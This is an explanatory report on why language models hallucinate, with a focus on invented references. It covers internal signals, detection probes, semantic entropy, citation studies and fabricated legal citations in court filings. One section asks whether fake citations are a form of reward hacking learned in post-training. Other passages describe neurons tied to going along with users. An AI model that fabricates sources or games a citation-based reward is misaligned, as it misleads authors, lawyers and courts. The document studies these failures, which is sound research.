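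Users may mind a partial answer less than no answer. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories (right, wrong and abstained) leave out hedged replies such as "I would guess". The categories also don't fit a request for ten references when the model can supply only six real ones. A useful test would give credit for those six and penalise any titles invented to complete the list.

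Models that reason before answering may err from other causes, such as failing to use a fact they have learned or stating something false in their reasoning. Language models used as graders can also reward errors, whatever the official penalty. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that these graders sometimes accept long, wrong solutions to mathematics problems.

A penalty also has little effect on a model that gives wrong answers with high confidence. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B's average confidence on the mathematics test was above 98%. Even with a penalty of 9, a model that confident would rarely abstain.

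## Signals inside a model that it does not know the answer

A model that confidently gives a wrong answer may still carry some internal sign that it does not know. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes one that Anthropic researchers found in their company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024. By default, the model tends to decline questions, but a familiar name switches this tendency off. A half-familiar name can switch it off too, and the model then makes something up.

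### How a familiar name switches off a refusal

The researchers first had the model continue the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", as a base model would. It wrote "Pickleball". When they asked it the same question in a chatbot conversation, it replied that it was sorry but could find no record of a sports figure by that name. When they asked about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball".

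To see what differed, the researchers had to look inside the model. A single neuron often takes part in many unrelated tasks, so they trained a substitute for some of the model's layers, made of 30 million artificial units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or an unfamiliar name. The researchers labelled the features by reading the texts that activated them, then traced which features strengthened or weakened others as the model produced an answer.

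A group of "can't answer" features appeared to be active for any question the chatbot received, and "unknown name" features strengthened them. Michael Jordan's name activated "known answer" features, which suppressed both groups. The researchers tested this explanation by changing the features' activity in the real model.

| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | "Known answer" features switched on | A seemingly random sport, such as chess |
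| Michael Jordan's sport | "Known answer" features suppressed | Sometimes "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Unknown name" features switched on | Not enough to make the model decline |
| A paper by Josh Batson | "Known answer" features switched on | An invented answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | "Known answer" features strongly suppressed | Eventually, the model declined |

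The last two rows concern references. Without intervention, the model declined to name a paper by Batson, who co-wrote the study. For Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, although the model evidently could not recall one of his papers. The mechanism seems to rely on recognising the person, which is a poor test of knowing what that person wrote.

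Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes. Even in those cases, it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The substitute model reproduces the original imperfectly and does not explain what determines which information the attention layers draw on. The researchers also had to make very large changes to the features, compared with their normal activity, to produce an effect, which suggests that other mechanisms are involved.

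### Recognising players, films, songs and cities

In an earlier study, *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found similar signals in open models, using many more names. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for features that separated the two groups across all four types. One feature for unknown names responded to the altered names "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

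Strengthening this feature made the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, decline to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. Removing it from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the feature for known names reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The researchers had found these features in the base model, but the same features controlled refusals in the chatbot, so post-training seems to have repurposed an existing signal.

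Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a feature that could predict a wrong answer just before the model gave it. The best one in a small Gemma chatbot had an AUROC of 0.73. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. An AUROC of 0.73 is useful, but many right and wrong answers still get similar warning scores.

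### Neurons associated with hallucination

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) returned to individual neurons. The researchers asked six open models trivia questions ten times each. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong, then trained a simple classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones using as few neurons as possible. The classifiers needed fewer than one in 1,000 of a model's neurons. On new trivia questions, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, they were correct 70–84% of the time, compared with 56–68% for classifiers that used random neurons. On biomedical questions, they were correct 66–76% of the time. On questions about things that do not exist, accuracy varied by model, with 97% for Llama-3.3-70B but 43% for Llama-3.1-8B, which was worse than with random neurons.

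Gao and colleagues then strengthened or weakened these neurons while the models ran. Strengthening them generally made the models more willing to accept false premises, follow misleading text, give up a correct answer when challenged and carry out harmful instructions. The researchers conclude that the neurons reflect a general tendency to go along with the user. The same neurons predicted errors in the base models, which suggests that the neurons come from pretraining.

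Weakening these neurons is not a remedy for wrong answers. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the experiment with two 4-billion-parameter models. Silencing the neurons lowered one model's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2% and the other's accuracy on biomedical questions from 48.6% to 47.7%. Silencing random neurons in the same layers lowered trivia accuracy to 48.2%, so the chosen neurons may account for only about one point of the trivia loss. In one model, 19 of the 22 selected neurons closely tracked others that the classifier had not selected. The selected neurons work as an indicator of hallucination, but they are not the only place where it happens.

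Researchers disagree about how well the indicator works on new subjects. For *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained classifiers on six kinds of task in five open models and tested each classifier on the other kinds. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the same kind of task and 0.563 on a different one, barely better than guessing. But the tasks included judging the tone of financial news, making moral judgements and finding security flaws in code. A wrong answer on these tasks is not necessarily a hallucination, so the drop is probably larger than it would be between subjects such as history and medicine. The performance of Gao and colleagues' classifiers fell much less between trivia and biomedical questions.

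### Probes that read the model's activity

A classifier of this kind, which reads a model's internal activity and outputs a warning score, is known as a probe. If the score passes a threshold, the product can mark the passage or stop the answer before the user sees it. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built probes that score each token (a word or part of a word) as the model writes it. The simplest version computes

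*p* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*),

where **h** is the list of numbers that represents the token in one of the model's late layers, **w** and *b* are learned in training, and σ turns the result into a probability. A stronger version also trains small additions to the model itself, called adapters, which can slightly change what it writes.

To get training data, the researchers had models write long, detailed answers, including some with references and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name, date and citation and labelled it as supported or not. In a test with deliberately inserted errors, this labelling caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

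In long answers, the adapter probe for Llama-3.3-70B caught 72% of invented details when its threshold was set to flag 10% of genuine ones. In an answer with 100 names, dates and citations, 10 of them invented, the probe would flag about 7 invented details and 9 genuine ones, so more than half of its warnings would be false.

Running a probe takes almost no extra compute, because it uses numbers that the model computes anyway. Labelling the data is expensive, but probes trained on one model's answers also work on another's, usually with an AUROC only 0.02–0.04 lower. An outsider could therefore check a suspect text by running it through an open model that has a probe. But the probes did worse on text from larger models, so a frontier model's output would probably be harder to check.

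The probes also worked well on medical answers, and even on mathematics, which they were not trained on. Text length affected their performance more than subject did. Probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, while in the reverse case the gap was less than 0.05. Because the probes detect invented details, they can miss a false link between two real things, such as a misattribution.

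Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to stop some of Llama-3.3-70B's answers to SimpleQA questions. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. The probe raised that share, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers. They consider this trade-off impractical for a real product.

### Disagreement among repeated answers

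Another method needs no training. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, the disagreement alone was a warning. *Semantic entropy*, the measure that Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed, turns such disagreement into a number. The system asks the same question several times and groups answers that mean the same thing, usually by having a second model check whether each implies the other. If *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*, the entropy is

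*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*.

Suppose a user asks a model five times where a little-known chemist was born, and it answers "Lyon", "In Lyon", "He was born in Lyon", "Grenoble" and "Dijon". The first three mean the same thing, so they are grouped together. The shares are then 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the entropy is 0.95. The entropy would be 0 if all five answers meant Lyon, and 1.61, the maximum for five answers, if each named a different city. Without the grouping, it would also be 1.61 here, because the three ways of saying Lyon would count as different answers. A product that withheld answers when the entropy was above 0.8 would withhold this one, which would be a false alarm if the chemist was born in Lyon.

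Farquhar and colleagues' method had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks. Obeso and colleagues compared it with their probes on Llama-3.3-70B. In the table, "caught" is the share of errors found when 10% of correct items trigger a false alarm.

| Test | Simple probe | Probe with adapters | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.87 (65% caught) | 0.90 (72%) | 0.71 (39%) |
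| Long medical answers | 0.87 (65%) | 0.91 (71%) | 0.60 (26%) |
| Short trivia answers | 0.95 (86%) | 0.98 (95%) | 0.81 (55%) |
| Mathematics problems | 0.86 (69%) | 0.88 (65%) | 0.79 (40%) |

The probes' developers ran this comparison and had to adapt semantic entropy to long answers, so another adaptation might do better. Long answers are still hard for the method, because each contains many claims and every claim needs its own score. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes a version that generates 25 answers to each prompt and checks every claim against all of them. An answer with 40 claims therefore requires 25 full answers and 1,000 comparisons.

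Another option is to train a probe to predict semantic entropy from a single answer. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) report in *Semantic Entropy Probes* that this avoids almost all the extra computation of repeated sampling and generalizes better to new kinds of data than earlier probes that predicted accuracy directly. Obeso and colleagues report that it is somewhat less accurate than repeated sampling.

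### The model's own stated confidence

The easiest signal to obtain is the model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. A product can request this estimate after each answer and withhold any answer that scores below, say, 90%. This takes one short extra reply and no access to the model's internals, so a user could do it too.

The estimate is useful only if it is lower for wrong answers than for right ones, which good calibration does not guarantee. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) reviewed published results for various confidence measures, including semantic entropy, and found that AUROCs on realistic factual questions mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85. The AUROC was at most 0.79 for GPT-4 on medical questions and 0.68–0.72 for GPT-4o-mini on biographies, which are longer and often concern obscure facts. Asking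 the model directly can work badly even when an internal signal exists. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names.

Yona and colleagues simulated the effect of blocking low-confidence answers from a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of questions wrong. With an AUROC of 0.71, reducing the errors to 5% meant withholding 52% of the correct answers. At 0.85, the loss was still about 28%, and it became negligible only at 0.95 or above. The 5% appears to be a share of all questions, because normally distributed scores would then give almost exactly these losses. If so, 100 questions at an AUROC of 0.71 would produce 36 right answers, 5 wrong ones and 59 refusals, and about one in eight of the delivered answers would still be wrong.

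They propose that models express doubt in words instead of declining to answer, so that "I'm not certain" means the model might answer differently if asked again. This keeps the correct answers available and may work well in conversation. It would help less with a list of references, because an author can paste the titles into a manuscript without the expressions of doubt.

### Why confident, consistent errors escape

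When a model has no information about something, its guesses tend to vary, so repeated sampling can expose them. But a model that has learned a false statement, or that strongly associates a name with the wrong fact, may give the same wrong answer every time. If the chemist was actually born in Nice, five answers of "Lyon" still have an entropy of 0, the best possible score. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method only for arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations.

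Models also make confident errors when they have the right answer stored. *HACK* (2025) found that 9–43% of hallucinations that occurred despite this knowledge came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. In one experiment with a Mistral model, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that about 20% of hallucinations passed the threshold for certainty. Lowering the threshold for a warning would catch more of these confident errors, but it would also flag many correct answers given with equal confidence.

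*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that errors repeated across samples stayed as common or became more common as models grew, and that four main types of detection method all struggled with them. Adding a probe on a second model helped, presumably because the second model had not always learned the same error. Two models trained on the same false web page could still make the same error, and detecting it requires outside evidence, such as a registry to check a name against.

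## What happens when models are asked for references

The audits of published papers could not link an invented reference to a particular model or request, but laboratory studies can. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured rates of invented references from 10.2% to 98.4% in a single experiment.

### A gap in a medical paper

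Maxim Topaz, who also led the *Lancet* audit, and his co-authors replaced one reference with a placeholder in each of 69 passages from published biomedical papers. They asked 26 models, released between March 2023 and May 2026, for the missing reference's title, authors, journal, year and an identifier. None of the models could search the web. As in the audit, the researchers counted a reference as invented if they could not find its title in PubMed or three other databases.

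Of the 24,518 responses, 55.4% were invented references. Another 30.9% named a real paper and gave an identifier that led to it, and 12.0% named a real paper without a working identifier. The other 1.7% were refusals. The worst model was the very small Ministral 3B, which invented references in 98.4% of its responses. The five models first released in 2026 did better than the rest, but still invented references 35.3% of the time.

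Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invented references, 10.2%, but that is a share of all its responses, including the 52.1% in which it declined on the grounds that it could not supply reliable bibliographic information. It invented 21.3% of the references it supplied. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and invented only about 13%, so a reference from Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to exist.

Claude Opus 4.8 was more cautious than the older Opus 4.6, which declined less than 3% of the time and named a real paper with a working identifier in 77.6% of its responses. The invention rate of Opus 4.6 must therefore lie between 13%, the lowest rate among models that seldom declined, and 22.4%. Per 100 requests, Opus 4.8 produced between 3 and 12 fewer invented references than Opus 4.6, but also about 40 fewer real ones. The two models differ in other ways, so refusals may not account for the whole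 gap. The experiment also cannot show what in Opus 4.8's training made it so cautious.

A reference to a real paper can still be wrong in its details. The table compares three models that named real papers about equally often.

| Model | Real paper with working identifier | Authors right, among those | Every field right, of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
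| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |

Across all the models, the journal and year were nearly always right for these papers, but the author list was right only 51.7% of the time. Models typically gave the correct first author and made up the others. Web search does not always prevent such errors. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (Szeider, 2026) describes a model with web search that changed "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" to "Manal Abu Hammad".

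In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference that Topaz and colleagues removed was itself invented, so they could check whether models repeat published inventions. The models rarely did, and made up new references instead. On a scale where 1 means identical, the new titles had an average similarity of 0.34 to the old ones, and the identifiers matched in 0.1% of cases.

The researchers did not check whether a real paper supported the passage, so a misattribution counted as a success.

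### Before and after post-training

The biomedical study compared finished products. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested open models at successive stages of training to see when they start inventing references. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. A model would be doing this if its training rewarded answers that looked well sourced and it learned to supply sources that did not exist. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and analysis before testing any model.

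The 900 questions covered US federal case law, scientific papers and medicine. A third were about well-known works, a third were about real but obscure ones (cited 2 to 49 times), and a third had no correct reference. The twelve models came from three families. Two were based on different sizes of Llama 3.1, with post-training by the Allen Institute for AI, and the third was the institute's own OLMo 2. Each family had a base model, a version trained on worked examples, a version then trained on preferences, and the final release.

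An answer counted as containing an invention if it included at least one invented reference, so an answer with no references counted as free of invention. On the obscure works, the estimated share of answers containing an invention rose from 4.8% for the base models to 56.7% for the final releases. When Naboulsi added three more models, the rise was smaller, from 8.1% to 44.8%.

Most of the increase came early in training. Compared with the base models, the odds of an invented reference were about 10 times higher after training on worked examples and 17 times higher after preference training, and the last stage did not raise them further.

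The base models' low rates of invented citations don't show that they cite reliably, because a model that rarely cites has few chances to invent a citation. OLMo 2's base model cited something in only 5% of its answers, compared with 76% for the final release.

### The effect of asking for citations

Naboulsi asked every model each question in four ways. One version contained only the question, and another also requested at least two academic citations. When citations were requested, the share of post-trained models' answers that contained an invention rose from 34.2% to 73.7%. For the base models it fell from 9.0% to 0.8%, mainly because they stopped citing.

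The fall turned out not to be a general rule. One of the three added models was the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, and its rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt requested citations. Naboulsi does not know why. The rise in post-trained models, from 35.2% to 74.9%, was almost the same as before the three models were added.

Length explains only part of the rise. A request for citations might lead to longer answers, which have more room for inventions, so the third version of the prompt was a request for a thorough answer of several paragraphs, similar in length to the answers with citations, with no mention of sources. Under this prompt, 45.5% of the post-trained models' answers contained an invention, 28 percentage points fewer than under the prompt that requested citations.

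The control did not equalise the number of references. Across all twelve models, answers to the citation request averaged 1.48 references and the long answers 0.97. If each reference had a 30% chance of being invented, adding a second reference would raise an answer's chance of containing an invention from 30% to 51%, even though the model was no less reliable. In the fifteen-model analysis, the request raised the odds of an invention 6.75 times as much in post-trained models as in base models. With the number of references held constant, this figure fell to 2.28. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from citing more, though Naboulsi warns that the calculation cannot cleanly separate the effect of the request from the effect of citing more, because the request itself changes how many references a model gives.

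The fourth version told the models that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation. Only 32% of the answers then cited anything, compared with 68% for the plain question.

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten commercial models 303 questions each without requesting references. None of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation, and Naser concludes that the prompt causes models to invent references. That conclusion is too strong, because the software defined a citation more strictly for these answers than for the rest of the study and could have missed a passing mention of a paper. Naboulsi's models also often cited works without the extra instruction, although those questions were already about cases and papers. A model that gives no references may still make other false claims.

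### Why Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven"

After post-training, invention rose for all three kinds of question. Naboulsi had predicted the largest rise for obscure works, where the right answer exists but the model probably hasn't memorised it and so might be especially likely to make up a reference. However, the additional rise for these works was too small to distinguish from zero.

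With twelve models, the experiment had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, so failing to find one meant little. With fifteen models, the chance was 83%, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. That is moderate evidence against the prediction, although the chance was still only 69% under the stricter threshold Naboulsi had registered for testing several hypotheses at once.

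The measurements are also rough. Software looked up each reference in databases, and a language model with web search judged those that the databases did not confirm. Naboulsi labelled 150 references by hand to check the results. With the sample weighted to represent the full set, the automatic check was right about 72% of the time. It caught 78% of the invented references, and 78% of the references it flagged as invented were invented. Nobody else labelled the sample, so we don't know how often a second person would have disagreed.

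The hand check also exposed a fault in the registered procedure, which accepted any reference that the databases appeared to confirm. Only 12 of 20 such references were real. Naboulsi had 6,852 doubtful references judged again and published the results with and without the corrections. The figures above use the corrected data. Under the original procedure, the citation request raised the post-trained models' rate from 31.7% to 57.2%, and the gap between this request and the request for a long answer was 13 points instead of 28.

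The judging model also became stricter partway through the run. It labelled 37% of references as invented in the first part and about half later, although the mix of references had barely changed. Naboulsi found no sign that this affected some training stages more than others, so the differences between stages are more trustworthy than the percentages.

Naboulsi's experiment never varied the reward, so even perfect measurements could not show whether reward caused the invented references. Post-trained models are also better at following instructions, and a model told to cite sources but unable to look any up may invent them without being rewarded for it.

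### Newer models and the search habit

Models cite sources without being asked when the subject is academic enough. For *RESEARCHMATH-14K* (2026), Son, Yi and colleagues collected 14,056 research-level mathematics problems, most of them unsolved, to train models. While doing so, they noticed that models often supported their reasoning with papers that did not exist. They compared four pairs of older and newer open models, none with internet access, on 90 of the problems. One program picked out everything in the models' reasoning that looked like a reference, and another searched the web to check whether each source existed.

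| Older → newer model | References per answer | Invented per answer | Share invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 → V4-Pro | 4.9 → 57.8 | 0.5 → 11.6 | 10.2% → 20.1% |
| Kimi K2 → K2.6 | 1.9 → 60.0 | 0.1 → 8.3 | 5.3% → 13.8% |
| Qwen3 30B → Qwen3.5 35B | 6.5 → 36.7 | 1.4 → 7.7 | 21.5% → 21.0% |
| Qwen3 235B → Qwen3.5 397B | 20.3 → 32.7 | 4.5 → 4.8 | 22.2% → 14.7% |

The newer model invented more references than the older one in every pair, but it invented a larger share of its references in only two. Together, the newer models gave 5.6 times as many references as the older ones and 5.0 times as many invented ones, so their share of inventions was slightly lower, about 17% compared with 19%. This is compatible with the lower rate that Topaz and colleagues found in 2026 models, because their prompts asked for exactly one reference. A newer model that can choose how many references to give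 can invent more of them even if each one is more likely to be real.

The counts include the models' reasoning as well as their final answers, so someone who reads only the answers will see fewer inventions than the table suggests. The counts are also not adjusted for length. If the newer models reason for longer, some of the increase may just come from the extra text.

Son and colleagues suggest that the newer models learned to cite during training with search. Developers often train a model with search tools and reward it for supporting its claims with sources it finds. The model may learn that a good answer contains papers and links. When it later has no search tool, it still cites sources but makes up the ones it would otherwise have looked up.

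They present this as a hypothesis, because the older and newer models also differ in size, data and other training. The habit clearly depends on the type of problem. Across the eight models, words such as "paper" or "journal" appeared in 67% of the answers to research problems but only 10% of the answers to school competition problems. One older model, Qwen3 235B, already gave 20 references per answer. Search training is probably not necessary for invention either, because invention rose steeply in Naboulsi's models after ordinary post-training.

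To test the hypothesis, a developer could train two copies of the same model on the same questions for the same length of time. The first would have a search tool and be rewarded for citing what it found, while the second would have no tool and be rewarded only for correct answers. If Son and colleagues are right, the first copy should cite more and invent more when both are tested without search. A third copy could train without the tool in half of its sessions and earn nothing for citations in those. If it stopped citing whenever search was off, this training would also give developers a remedy.

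A developer with saved versions of a model from before and after its search training could compare them offline, which would take fewer resources. The comparison would be less conclusive if other training happened at the same time.

Changing the prompt can also reduce invented citations. Son and colleagues gave one of the older models, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, 500 problems with and without an instruction to attempt the problem itself and identify any steps it could not resolve. With the instruction, the share of responses containing invented citations fell from 38% to 7%. A language model labelled the responses, and the researchers do not say which part of the instruction helped. Perhaps a model is less likely to invent a paper to support a step when it can mark that step as unresolved.

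### Whether famous works are safe

Models invent fewer references on familiar topics, but they still invent some. As Naser reports, Linardon and colleagues found that GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression and 28–29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. Depression has an enormous literature, so the 6% suggests that seeing too little about a work is not the only reason models invent references.

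Naser's own study found a similar pattern. The failure rate was 27% for references on language processing and AI, about 40% for biomedicine and climate science, and 50% for structural engineering, which has less freely available literature. All ten models also did worse when the prompt asked for "recent and influential" works than when it asked for "seminal and foundational" ones. The published rates for these two requests, 74.1% and 55.0%, are hard to reconcile with the study's overall rate of 42%, so the direction of the difference is more credible than its size.

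The overall rate is too high, because Naser's strict matching rejected many real works with garbled details. With a looser match, the rate falls to about 17%. Of 75 borderline references checked, 71 were real, so the looser figure is probably closer to the truth.

The real works the models named were unusually famous. Their median citation count ranged from 359 to over 1,000, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for a typical work in these fields. Models evidently recall famous works more easily. But an invented work has no citations to count, so these figures cover only the real works and don't measure how often a model fails when the right answer is a famous paper.

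A model that can choose its own references can stick to works it can cite correctly. Naser cites an early study in which GPT-4 invented 18% of the references in its short literature reviews and GPT-3.5 invented 55%. Models had much less choice when they had to supply the missing references in the biomedical passages.

Naboulsi's questions about well-known works come closest to a direct test. Half of the scientific questions concerned papers with at least 10,000 citations. Post-training increased invention on well-known works too, and in the fifteen-model analysis the increase was steeper than on obscure works. The models may still remember the famous papers, since an answer that names the right paper but adds an invented one counts as a failure. Asking for at least two citations encourages such answers.

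Fame therefore helps a model recall the paper itself more than it helps with the rest of the answer. A model may recall a paper's title and still make up its co-authors, or credit a famous paper to the wrong person, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it credited one to Karpathy.

### Missing knowledge or a learned reward

If models invent references because they lack knowledge, invention should depend on what a model has stored, and much of the evidence fits this. In the biomedical study, whenever a developer had models of several sizes, the smallest produced the fewest references with a working identifier. For Alibaba's Qwen3, the share of references with a working identifier rose from 0.9% with 8 billion parameters to 12.9% with 235 billion. Guesses also tend to vary, so references that a model repeats should be more likely to be real. When Naser gave a model the same prompt three times, 89%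 of the references that appeared at least twice matched a real work, compared with 29% of those that appeared only once.

Missing knowledge explains the effect of requesting citations less well. A model's weights, and so its knowledge, are the same whatever the prompt, yet the request doubled the share of answers containing an invention. Missing knowledge explains why a reference is wrong, but not why the model attempts one when it could decline. Claude Opus 4.8's refusals show that a model can decline when it lacks the knowledge to answer.

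So models do seem to learn to supply a reference whether or not they can recall one. It is much less clear that rewards teach them this. Scoring that gives no credit for "I don't know" would encourage the habit, but in Naboulsi's models most of the rise came with the worked examples, before any training on preferences or rewards. At that stage a model only imitates answers. If the examples cite sources, it can learn to cite sources without learning which ones it can recall.

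Naboulsi did show that a careless reward could make the problem worse. A simple program that scored answers only by how their citations looked rated the final OLMo 2 model above its base version in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of references, that figure fell to 52%, close to chance, which showed that the program was rewarding quantity. A developer who scored answers this way would favour models that invent more references, but nobody has shown that the rewards used to train these models worked this way.

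Another of Naboulsi's experiments suggests that a model may contain information it does not use. A probe on the post-trained 8-billion-parameter Llama model distinguished invented references from real ones with an AUROC of 0.89, while a measure of how hard each question was did little better than chance. A probe trained on general true and false statements failed completely on references. Even when researchers can read a signal inside the model, the model may not be able to act on it.

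Most likely, gaps in knowledge determine which references a model gets wrong, and training determines whether it fills a gap with an invented reference or responds that it can't provide one. To find out how much of this training effect comes from rewards, researchers would have to train copies of the same model with different rewards. For example, they could reward one copy for every reference and the other only for references found in a database. If both copies then invented references equally often without the database, the reward would not be the cause.

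## Legal research with and without a case database

If gaps in knowledge determine which references a model gets wrong, letting it look them up should help. Law is a good field for testing this because lawyers use both general chatbots, which may answer from memory, and research tools that search a database of real cases. In June 2023, a federal court in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty in *Mata v. Avianca* after a lawyer filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Courts around the world have since dealt with about 2,000 filings that contained hallucinated material.

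### Fake cases in court filings

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of these filings called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, along with some in which AI use was only alleged. The database had 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them American, when Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, downloaded it on 12 October 2026. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the American cases and lawyers for 587. Cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 so far. Willison (2025) quotes Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, who points out that most Americans cannot afford a lawyer and so turn to free or cheap AI tools.

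The database does not name the tool in about four in five of the American lawyers' cases. About 57 of the 117 cases that do name one involve ChatGPT or another GPT model, 14 involve Claude, and 30 to 40 involve products sold to lawyers. The data cannot establish whether specialised legal tools are more reliable, because nobody knows how many sound filings each tool helped to write. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) nevertheless reports that the data suggest they are. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a legal product from Westlaw's owner. The appeals court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

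Many of the errors involve real authorities rather than invented ones. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, counted 2,203 matters in the database and found that in 933 of them, or 42%, a party had cited a real authority for something it does not support. Because the database covers only errors that somebody noticed and a court then mentioned, it can't show what proportion of filings contain hallucinations. It probably also understates the share of misattributions, which are harder to notice than invented cases.

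It is also hard to tell whether the problem is still growing. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, more than the 526 in all of 2025. But Straight Arrow's *Where does the most AI legal slop come from?* gives 25 cases for the first quarter of 2025 and 249 for the last. Two quarters at that later pace would bring about 500 cases, so the increase in early 2026 was modest. Keckley's *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (2026) reports a legal scholar's finding that the worldwide number fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Some of that fall may disappear as older decisions come to light and Charlotin adds them.

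### Testing the tools that search

Sellers of legal research tools have presented retrieval grounding as the solution. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic test of such claims. The researchers publicly registered their 202 questions before the test, 40 of them copied from an existing legal test set and a bar exam course. Of the 202, 80 were on general legal research, 70 concerned points that vary by place or time, 30 concerned simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

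The researchers put the questions to LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research searches cases and statutes, while Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles by the company's own lawyers. People with legal training graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. For example, an answer that correctly said the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, would count as a hallucination. A refusal, or a correct answer with no citation for its main points, counted as incomplete.

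| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column is calculated from the others. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have the same overall hallucination rate, but Ask Practical Law AI's rate is that low because it gave few complete answers. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to contain errors. The researchers deliberately chose difficult questions, so the rates do not estimate how often a lawyer would meet a hallucination in ordinary work.

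For comparison, Magesh and colleagues gave the questions to GPT-4 without any documents. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reports a 43% hallucination rate for GPT-4. Westlaw's tool appears to run on GPT-4, so the drop from 43% to Westlaw's 33% comes closest to measuring what retrieval added. The comparison is rough because GPT-4 was instructed to cite cases and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. That probably made it guess more, which would exaggerate the benefit of retrieval.

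Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to AI-Assisted Research and granted it only after the first results, which covered its weaker product, had come out. LexisNexis released a new version of its tool after the test and said its promise was "not perfection", only that linked citations would be free of hallucinations. This promise is much narrower than a lawyer might assume, because a link to a real case satisfies it even if the case contradicts the statement it is cited for. According to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), Charlotin tracked changes in vendors' marketing and found that most had overclaimed and later backed down, at least implicitly.

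These products have changed since 2024, but no one seems to have published a comparable test of the current versions. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) and Demir still rely on the range of 17% to 33%.

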